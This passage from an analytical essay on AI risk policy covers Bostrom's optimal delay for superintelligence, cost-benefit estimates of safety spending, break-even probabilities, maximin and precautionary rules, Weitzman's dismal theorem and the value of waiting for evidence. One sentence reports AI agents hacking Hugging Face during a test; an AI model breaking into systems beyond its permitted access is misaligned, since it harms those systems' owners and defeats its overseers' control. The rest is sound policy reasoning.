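The best delays are shorter than the risks might suggest. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best choice is to wait eight months and then launch with an 18.6 percent chance of killing everyone. When safety work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that an early launch can be better even at high risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice without discounting is to launch immediately, but with a 3 percent discount rate it is to wait 29 years.

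Other assumptions have smaller effects. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the 2.6-year delay in the third column disappears. Adding mild risk aversion brings back a delay of about a year.

Safety work probably progresses unevenly, and Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after someone has built the dangerous system, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 percent a year until the system exists. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the following year, and 5 percent for five years after that. A pause of 1.3 years would remove almost half the risk, while another year would remove only 5 percent of the remaining risk. In this scenario, the best pause is nine months if today's risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent.

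If society could also speed up the earlier period, when safety work is slow, it often should. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that society should quickly reach the ability to build superintelligence, then be ready to slow down before using it fully.

The advice depends on the guess that safety work will speed up at that point, which nobody has yet observed. It also requires developers to keep the finished system under control during the pause. Holding back a system's release doesn't by itself make it harmless, as OpenAI's agents showed when they hacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

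### Future generations, consent and the 1,400-year life

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects mainly that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this, presents the interests of living people as one perspective among several, and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks these caveats are a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally.

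Extending Bostrom's formula shows how much this omission matters. Suppose people value the survival of future generations as much as 1,400 more years of life for each person now living. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to about seven years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6 to 9.5 percent. If they value future generations ten times as much, the delay is about 28 years and the risk 1.1 percent. Waiting does very little harm to future generations, since they will not die before the launch. Their interests are a strong argument against launching early, though not necessarily against ever launching, because they too would benefit from longer lives. Bostrom would probably not dispute this, since he argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely.

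Häggström also points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom does argue that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, while young and comfortable people lose less by waiting, so giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay. But showing that a launch would be good for people does not give anyone the right to risk their lives without asking them.

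The formula's result also does not depend on how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would then pass the test, though few people would accept this trade on behalf of others. The three survivors could expect 4,200 years of life in total, compared with 4,000 for all hundred people without the launch.

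Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom answers a related objection, that a life is more or less complete after about seventy years. He says people may think so because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the cure would remove. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it also suggests that they would be reluctant to gamble with them.

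Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. It is conservative only if superintelligence does cure ageing and everyone gets the treatment. If there is only a 10 percent chance of this after a successful launch, and people otherwise live 40 more years, the acceptable risk falls from 97 to 77 percent. At a 1 percent chance, it falls to 25 percent. Bostrom accepts that a cure for ageing that did not require superintelligence would also weaken the case for haste, because people could wait for safer AI without dying of old age in the meantime.

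### Paying for safety

Most guardrails take money or time and make a disaster somewhat less likely, but don't permanently prevent the launch of superintelligence. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines this tradeoff. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that a probability of 1 percent is enough to justify actions "that are economically large and meaningful."

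In the model, extinction threatens at the end of a ten-year period, and society can spend a share of GDP each year to make it less likely. Jones's baseline assumes that

- the risk without any spending is 1 percent over the decade;
- unlimited spending could remove half of it;
- spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

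On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The figure falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, and rises to 29.5 percent if people give modest weight to a future population the size of today's.

Jones also works out when spending nothing is best. This happens, roughly, when

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If safety work were five times less effective, or the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would fall below 1. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The average best share was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of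 the simulations it was zero.

These percentages are probably far too high, even if every assumption is right. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but by Jones's figures people would pay only 0.6 years of GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. The factor *T* seems to be the reason, because it makes the test compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of only one. A simpler calculation also suggests that the percentages are too high. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first dollar, which is the most effective, would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be nothing.

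In the published version, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered. That may be true, but it depends mainly on how effective the spending is. Some spending would be worthwhile if the first dollars were more than about two and a half times as effective as the baseline assumes. This seems quite possible, since a developer can fix the most obvious dangers for far less than a noticeable share of GDP.

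Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start instead from a list of measures and their prices. They estimate that a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. They also judge that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. Discounting this by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is well above the programme's cost.

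Their choices of discount rate and value per life are deliberately cautious. With less cautious choices and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, they put the benefit at more than 20 times the cost. The risk reduction is the weakest part of the estimate because it is their own judgement. Most of the programme consists of measures against pandemics, and AI safety accounts for no more than about $10 billion of it. On their cautious figures, the AI safety part would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade.

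Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of future generations. A government that treated the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. They would still let governments fund projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. This is a sensible limit for a democratic government, but it makes the result a minimum for anyone who cares about future people more than the average voter does.

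### Break-even probabilities

Because the effect of a guardrail is so hard to estimate, a regulator can turn the calculation around and ask how large the effect would have to be. The break-even probability is the reduction in risk at which the benefit just equals the cost:

break-even reduction = yearly cost / (number of lives × value per life)

A guardrail that costs the United States $30 billion a year would be worth its cost if it cut the yearly chance of human extinction by about 1 in 110,000, counting only the deaths of the country's 340 million people. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3,400 trillion, and $30 billion is 0.0000088 of that. The guardrail would cost each American $88 a year, which is what people typically pay to avoid a 1 in 110,000 risk of death.

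Whether a guardrail can achieve this depends on how large the risk is to begin with. The tournament forecasts of extinction by 2100, and the 10 percent over ten years that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave, translate into these requirements if the hazard is constant:

| Forecast | Extinction risk per year | Share of the risk that the guardrail must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 18% |
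| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 2% |
| Hubinger, above 10% in ten years | 1% or more | less than 0.1% |

If the true risk were one in a million a year, the guardrail would fail the test even if it worked perfectly, unless it also prevented smaller disasters.

A halt to AI development that lowered US incomes by 1 percent would cost about $290 billion a year, and the break-even reduction in risk would rise to about 1 in 12,000. Multiplying $10 million by the change in the probability of death works only when that change is small. For large changes it overstates what people would pay, since nobody with an ordinary income could pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent chance of death.

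### How both answers can hold

A person can consistently accept a 97 percent risk of extinction and also pay $30 billion a year to reduce the risk by 1 in 110,000. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, while the break-even test puts a price on making the risk slightly smaller. Someone who thinks a launch is worth the risk can still want to make it safer.

Bostrom's assumptions make safety more valuable. If people could expect to live another 1,400 years after a successful launch, lowering the risk of that launch by 1 in 110,000 would give each of them more than four extra days of life on average. The same reduction would give them about three hours if they could expect only 40 years.

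The two arguments conflict only when the guardrail causes delay. In Bostrom's simplest model, each year of waiting gives the average person a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the cure for ageing arrives. Cutting the risk of the launch by 1 in 110,000 would then justify a delay of only about three hours. To justify a three-month delay, the cut would have to be about 0.6 percentage points if that risk was already small. These figures apply to a delay of superintelligence itself. Delaying an ordinary new model does much less harm if it has little effect on when superintelligence arrives, and a guardrail that developers can carry out while they go on working may cause no delay at all.

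## Decision rules for when no probability can be trusted

An expected-value calculation needs a probability, and a regulator may not trust any of the available ones. Decision theorists have devised rules for this situation that compare options by, for example, their worst outcomes or how well they do across many scenarios. These rules often lead to different choices, so the rule a government picks largely determines its policy.

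### Proceed, pace or halt

Suppose a government can let AI development proceed freely, pace it with tests and delays, or halt it. The risk is either small or large, and the government does not know which. The table gives the value of each choice compared with a halt, in invented units. Regret is the difference between the value of a choice and the value of the best choice at the same level of risk.

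| Choice | If the risk is small | If the risk is large | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −300 | −300 | 300 |
| Pace | 80 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin picks the option with the best worst outcome, which here is halting. It considers only each option's worst outcome, so it would still pick halting if proceeding were worth a million when the risk is small. Minimax regret compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. Halting falls short by 100 if the risk is small, and proceeding falls short by 300 if the risk is large. Pacing falls short by at most 40, so this rule picks pacing.

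Expected value depends on *p*, the probability that the risk is large:

proceed = 100 − 400*p*

pace = 80 − 120*p*

halt = 0

Proceeding is best if *p* is below about 7 percent, pacing is best from there up to 67 percent, and a halt is best above that. (*p* is not the probability of a catastrophe, since even a large risk may never lead to one.)

The government does not need to know *p* exactly. If it is confident that *p* lies between 10 and 50 percent, pacing is the best option across that range. If the range is 1 to 20 percent, it can rule out a halt but not choose between pacing and proceeding. A cautious government could then compare the two at the least favourable probability in the range, 20 percent, where pacing is worth 56 and proceeding 20. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives a simpler case. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between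 $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it without estimating any probabilities.

Some recommend treating every possibility as equally likely when nothing is known about *p*. In the table, this makes *p* 50 percent and favours pacing. Sunstein calls the assumption arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the government splits "large risk" into three equally damaging dangers, such as misuse, loss of control and war, there are four possibilities instead of two. *p* then rises to 75 percent, and the advice changes to a halt without any new evidence.

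Minimax regret has a comparable weakness. Suppose someone proposes a reckless crash programme that would yield 400 if the risk is small and −1,000 if it is large. The rule rejects the programme, but adding it to the list raises the largest regret from pacing to 320 while the largest regret from proceeding stays at 300, so the rule now picks proceeding.

### Larger losses

If the losses from a large risk are 100 times greater, they come to 30,000 for proceeding and 4,000 for pacing. Halting is still the best choice under maximin, and it is now also the best under minimax regret, because a government that halts can regret at most the 100 it gave up. Under expected value, halting is best whenever *p* is above about 2 percent, and proceeding is best only when *p* is below 0.08 percent.

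With the original losses, a government should halt only if the risk is more likely than not to be large, but with the greater losses, a one-in-fifty chance is enough to justify halting. The government may therefore learn more by studying how bad the harm could be than by refining its estimate of *p*.

These results also assume that halting is harmless. If halting allowed a less careful rival to build the same system, the loss from halting might be 5,000 when the risk is large. Maximin and minimax regret would then both lead to pacing, even with the greater losses.

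### Weighted averages and robust choice

Farber's *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) calls maximin "a blunt tool" when precaution is expensive. One alternative is α-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best outcomes, with weight α on the worst. At an α of 0.5, pacing scores 20, halting 0 and proceeding −100. This is the expected-value formula with α in place of *p*, but α measures how pessimistic the government wants to be, not a probability it believes.

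Farber likes this rule because it requires officials to state plainly which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how much weight to give each. Politicians and voters can argue about those judgements, whereas experts might bury them in a technical model.

Farber defends caution about unknown odds, even though it can look irrational. In a classic experiment, people can bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls or on one with an unknown mixture. Most prefer the known urn whichever colour they have to bet on, which no single belief about the unknown urn can justify. Farber argues that if two models of a danger give completely different answers, we probably don't understand the danger, and there may be possibilities we haven't considered, as if the urn also contained green balls. The same could be true of extinction risk, where experts' estimates differ eightfold.

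Robust choice means choosing an option that does tolerably well in many possible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. In the version developed at the research organisation RAND, a computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. Analysts find the conditions under which the policy fails, redesign it and run it again. For an AI guardrail, they might vary the speed of progress, the quality of safety tests and the behaviour of rivals. If a three-month delay worked well except when a competitor released an equivalent model within weeks, they could add a way to end the delay early and test the revised policy.

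In a simpler form of robust choice, a government could set a limit on losses, rejecting any option that might lose more than 50 and taking the best of the rest. With the original losses it would choose pacing, and with the greater losses only a halt would remain. Someone still has to choose the limit and decide which scenarios count, but robust choice shows which assumptions a policy depends on, which a single expected value would hide.

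### The precautionary principle

Treaties and laws more often use the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak form, which says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if nobody has established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

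The weak principle removes an excuse for doing nothing, but it is compatible with pacing AI, halting it, or even proceeding if the drawbacks of every protective measure outweigh its benefits. The strong principle seems to give a definite answer, since nobody can prove that advanced AI is safe.

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that it forbids every option, including regulation, because every option creates some risk. For example, a government that must avoid any unproven risk could not allow medical AI, but it could not ban the software either, because radiologists would then miss cancers that it would have found.

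Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is popular because people apply it to only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to believe that nature is benign. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to probability, and overlook the side effects of regulation.

This objection is convincing against a principle that treats all harms alike, but weaker against one that applies only to catastrophes, because missed cancers, though serious, are not comparable to extinction. Sunstein accepted this, and in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he argued for precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. According to Farber, Sunstein proposed several strengths of this principle. The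 mildest only requires regulators to consider unlikely catastrophes. A stronger one requires them to buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, with a size that depends on its price. The strongest requires them to try to eliminate the worst case.

International lawyers have begun to apply the principle to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines it as a basis for an international obligation to regulate AI, and notes that it has already spread from environmental protection to public health and dangerous technologies.

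### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower precautionary principle in 2006, which Sunstein's 2024 essay discusses at length. Gardiner imagined a choice between a gamble where you either win $100 or get shot and one where you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. A person with no idea of the odds should take the second, as maximin recommends.

Gardiner took his conditions for using the rule from John Rawls, who had relied on maximin in his theory of justice:

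- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic, not merely imaginable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that this principle does not match people's intuitions, even in standard environmental cases, and suggests that the varied precautions people take in navigation match those intuitions better.

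For AI, extinction plainly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because people care a great deal about the cures and wealth that a permanent halt might deny them. Pacing development would give up much less, only 20 of a possible 100 in the table, and would avoid most of the loss. Gardiner's conditions therefore support pacing over proceeding better than they support halting over pacing, although maximin applied mechanically would lead to a halt.

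Sunstein considers several objections. One is that the rule is trivial if precaution costs almost nothing, since everyone would take it anyway. Another is that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein replies that this objection depends on probabilities, which by assumption nobody has. The objection is stronger when people know the range of the probability. If the chance of a terrible outcome is certainly between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, refusing to accept that risk for any benefit seems excessive.

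Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually give at least a range. But AI may be one of the exceptions. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10 percent or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer.

Even then, maximin can be ruinous. A society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything preventing a few of them and have nothing left for harms that are 90 percent likely. In another of Sunstein's examples, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but one who can easily bear the loss may sensibly allow it.

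Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the losses from precaution are not too large. He warns that new technologies may also promise "miracles", which a ban would prevent. Even so, he considers strong protective measures reasonable when catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may then take too many precautions.

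Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. One is aversion to unknown probabilities. The other, which Buchak considers the better foundation, is risk-avoidance, which gives more weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. If only the lack of reliable numbers justifies caution, a government should relax its guardrails once it has a trusted estimate, whereas risk-avoidance would allow it to remain cautious.

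### The dismal theorem

Sometimes how bad a catastrophe could get is a bigger problem than how likely it is. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year of a $1 billion disaster, and that every tenfold increase in damage makes a disaster ten times less likely. Each tenfold increase then adds another $100 million to the expected yearly loss, so the total keeps growing as long as larger disasters are possible. If every tenfold increase made a disaster 100 times less likely instead, the successive amounts would be $100 million, $10 million, $1 million and so on, and the total would approach about $111 million.

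A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme events falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance itself makes tails fat. Suppose changes in consumption follow a bell curve. If analysts knew how wide the curve was, they could treat very large losses as almost impossible. But they have to estimate its width from limited data, so there is always some chance that it is much wider than they estimate. Averaging over the possible widths gives a Student *t* distribution, which has much fatter tails.

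The value of extra consumption also rises steeply as people become poorer. Let *Y* be the change in the logarithm of consumption and η the coefficient of risk aversion. What society would pay today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is then proportional to

the average of e^(−η*Y*)

As losses get larger, e^(−η*Y*) grows exponentially, while the probability of such losses shrinks only like a power of their size, so the average of e^(−η*Y*) is infinite. Taken literally, this result means that society should give up almost everything it has to guard against extreme losses, so the calculation is no longer useful for making decisions.

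Weitzman made the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. This minimum depends on λ, the value of avoiding the catastrophe, in years of consumption per person. With a risk aversion of 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. If λ is 100, roughly the value of a statistical life, the analysis has to include losses of up to 99 percent of consumption. If λ is 1,000, because the end of civilisation is worse than the sum of individual deaths, the figure is 99.9 percent. The dismal theorem holds that the price of protection grows without limit as λ does, so the result depends on λ, whose value nobody knows.

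Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem requires very strong assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If so, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. But societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

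Fat tails alone are also not enough for the theorem to hold. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability of consumption near a very low level *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and the theorem holds only if risk aversion is at least *k* + 1. Nordhaus estimated *k* at about 3 from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, so risk aversion would have to be at least 4. This part of his reply is less secure than it looks, because the exponents he estimated describe cumulative probabilities and so correspond to *k* + 1. That lowers the required risk aversion to about 3, and to roughly 2.3 for the deepest collapses, compared with Weitzman's own figure of 2.

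Nordhaus also objected that the theorem does not model any policy. If no measure can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice between measures, however much they add to the expected loss. The possibility of extinction is therefore no reason to adopt an AI guardrail that works only against moderate accidents.

For climate change, Nordhaus used ice-core records to put an upper limit on how much the planet could warm for each doubling of carbon dioxide. AI has no such record, and we can learn little from past recessions about a permanent loss of human control. Nordhaus accepted that Weitzman's dismal theorem might fit other dangers better, and he included "robotic enslavement" in a list of possibilities that deserve attention. Weitzman (2011) was more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the technical details.

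Nordhaus suggests a test of whether the most extreme events matter to a decision. Suppose that planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years means building no closer than 100 metres to a fault. Planners can repeat the analysis with the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then in 10,000, and so on. If the distance hardly changes, they can ignore the tail. If it grows to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the tail dominates, and no distance is best. A regulator could test an AI guardrail the same way, by adding ever more extreme scenarios and checking whether the preferred guardrail changes.

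### Tiny probabilities

Putting a finite value on survival keeps most tiny probabilities from dominating a calculation. At $10 million per American life, a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction is an expected loss of only $3.4 million a year. But if future generations are worth a million times as much as the living, the expected loss is $3.4 trillion, more than a tenth of the country's yearly output. The policy would then depend on a probability that no forecaster could estimate accurately.

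The same reasoning can support the opposite policy. An AI that a government halts may have had a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity from an asteroid or a plague. When the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and the chance that it prevents one are both guesses, nobody can tell which is larger, and the huge stakes magnify the error in each guess.

One remedy is to ignore scenarios below some threshold of plausibility, as Gardiner and Farber do. The threshold should apply to a type of harm as a whole, not to each scenario that leads to it. A thousand separate routes to extinction, each with a one-in-a-million chance, add up to a risk of about one in a thousand, which a regulator would miss by dismissing them one at a time.

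The case for AI guardrails does not have to rest on tiny probabilities. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and even a tenth of that would be far larger than the probabilities that cause this problem.

### The case for caution

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired the International AI Safety Report, argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that caution is needed because companies are racing to build systems smarter than people, and nobody knows how to make such systems behave as intended. The stakes are so high that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, and Bengio thinks the arguments he has heard fall far short. Governments can't wait until the danger is obvious, because laws and treaties take years to put in place and nobody knows when dangerous systems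 will arrive.

Bengio accepts that slower AI progress could mean losing extraordinary benefits, but he would rather see a cure for cancer found a bit later than risk everyone's death or the loss of democracy. He thinks the people who most want to accelerate often have a financial interest in doing so, while everyone else bears much of the risk.

Bengio goes too far when he writes that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle. In the table, expected value, minimax regret and maximin can each recommend something different, and expected value favours proceeding if a large risk is unlikely enough. His argument is stronger if one accepts his premises about the stakes, since larger losses move most of the rules towards caution.

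When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds, Tokson thinks policymakers should follow maximin and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He therefore prefers meaningful regulation to either leaving developers alone or adopting a flexible wait-and-see policy.

Tokson also denies that estimates of extinction risk are baseless. Forecasters can look at fields in which AI already outperforms people, at systems that have behaved in ways their designers didn't intend, and at what happened to other species when humans spread. Extinctions now occur at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. But if these comparisons yield usable probabilities, maximin is less necessary, and the appropriate guardrails may be milder.

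Tokson relies heavily on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a majority did so only for some wordings of the question. His practical proposal is also much milder than his rule. Strict maximin might well demand a halt, but he supported a California bill with basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models.

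### The case for a presumption of freedom

The philosopher Max More proposed the opposite presumption in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as critical to humanity and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. They must count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, treat natural risks as seriously as technological ones, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. More argues that if the precautionary principle had been widely applied in the past, it would have prevented water chlorination, electricity and X-rays. People learn by acting, so stopping a technology also stops them from learning how to make it safer.

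More allows restrictions if a harm is both severe and reasonably probable, the restriction is proportionate, and someone reviews the decision later. But his priorities conflict on whether to act now against the risk of AI extinction. He puts immediate threats before distant ones and more certain threats before less certain ones, which counts against acting now. He also puts irreversible harms before temporary ones, which counts in favour.

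Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the term permissionless innovation for a similar view, that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking officials. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that a precautionary default would bring fewer services, lower quality, higher prices and slower growth. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he acknowledges that there are many hybrids of the two approaches but considers it crucial which one the law starts from. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that the instinct to legislate usually goes further than the evidence justifies.

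Thierer's favourite cautionary example is nuclear power, which he thinks excessive precaution has nearly destroyed. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he said that policies built on hypothetical worst cases prevent many good outcomes. He accepts that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic." Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but few forecasters call it highly probable. If a harm has to meet all five conditions, a 10 percent chance of extinction would not justify precaution. Such a test seems too demanding, since no sensible person would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

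Strong precaution and the presumption of freedom share a weakness. When nobody can prove that a technology is safe or dangerous, whoever bears the burden of proof loses, so assigning that burden decides the matter before anyone looks at the evidence. A regulator can avoid this by asking both sides for things they can supply. Developers can provide test results and a plan for containing failures, and opponents of a guardrail can estimate its cost.

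### Matching the rule to the facts

A presumption of freedom suits harms that appear quickly, remain small and can be put right, especially if the people who cause them have to pay. A program that summarises documents fits this description because users will notice its mistakes, and its developer can correct it or compensate them. Strong precaution could suit a narrow use with a safe and equally good substitute, because people would lose almost nothing from a ban.

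Expected value works best for decisions that regulators make often and with some evidence, because errors partly cancel out over many decisions. It can also guide a rarer decision if the same option is best at every credible probability. Minimax regret is useful when a needless restriction and a missing one would do similar amounts of damage and everyone agrees on the list of options.

Maximin is appropriate only when a catastrophe is realistic and irreversible, its probability can't be reliably estimated, and the precaution against it sacrifices little and has no comparable worst case of its own. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft may qualify. A worldwide halt probably does not, unless people would lose little by it or the danger is so great that the loss hardly matters. Robust choice is better suited to guardrails that regulators can adjust,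 such as how long a model is tested or how many people may use it.

A single AI system may call for more than one rule. A government could let hospitals use an existing model freely, weigh the expected costs and benefits of letting it screen job applicants, and apply maximin before allowing a much stronger successor to improve itself without supervision.

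## Whether to wait for evidence, and what waiting teaches

People often find out what a technology does only after many of them depend on it, so a regulator who trusts none of the estimates may have to wait until then for better ones. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the need is obvious, change has become slow, difficult and expensive.

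*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control weakens because people arrange their work around a technology and then have an interest in keeping it. A hospital that has let radiologists go because software reads most of its scans can't easily switch the software off. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can later correct or reverse, instead of urging governments to predict better. This advice is less famous than the dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) says that researchers often cite the dilemma without engaging deeply with his work.

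*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those rules can be as hard to undo as the technology. But waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

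Several AI companies faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. Nobody had proved the models were dangerous, but a company can later relax a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary.

### What a wait is worth

Waiting for evidence helps only if people learn something in the meantime. They can learn about some effects by waiting, through laboratory tests or research that doesn't require using the technology. Other effects appear only in real use, so people have to learn about them by deploying it.

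Suppose an AI system used at full scale earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it earns nothing and causes an irreversible loss of 300. Using it at a smaller scale reduces the gain and the loss in proportion.

| Choice | How people learn | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully now | Makes no difference | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 4 |
| Wait one period, then deploy if safe | Waiting reveals the truth | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
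| Wait one period | Only use reveals the truth | 0 |
| Run a trial at one-fifth scale, then deploy if safe | Use reveals the truth | 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.4 |

If waiting reveals the truth, it is worth 5.5 more than deploying at once, because it gives up 9.5 of expected earnings in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 15. This difference is the option value of waiting, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

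If the truth can be learned only through use, the regulator learns nothing by waiting a period. With one period of earnings left, deployment would then be worth 9.5 − 15, or −5.5. The best choice at that point is never to deploy, which is worth 0.

Even when waiting is sure to reveal whether a system is harmful, deploying at once has the higher expected value if the chance of harm is below about 3.2 percent. Evidence is also rarely perfect. With a 5 percent chance of harm, either the wait or the trial must catch a harmful system at least 63 percent of the time to beat immediate deployment.

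Whether the harm can be stopped matters just as much. Suppose the harm causes a loss of 150 per period and stops when people withdraw the system. Deploying now is then worth more than waiting (11.5 against an unchanged 9.5), because the first period of use reveals the problem and the regulator can prevent the second half of the loss.

The trial works because one-fifth of the use is assumed to cause one-fifth of the damage. This is plausible for a system that might give bad medical advice, but not for one that could escape human control or help someone release a pathogen. If a small trial could cause the whole loss of 300, running it would be worth −3.6, worse than never using the system.

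### Slow adoption when damage is permanent

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly society should adopt a new technology when society can learn about its dangers by waiting. Each sector of the economy chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely the technology is to be dangerous.

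A sector should switch once

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × *K*

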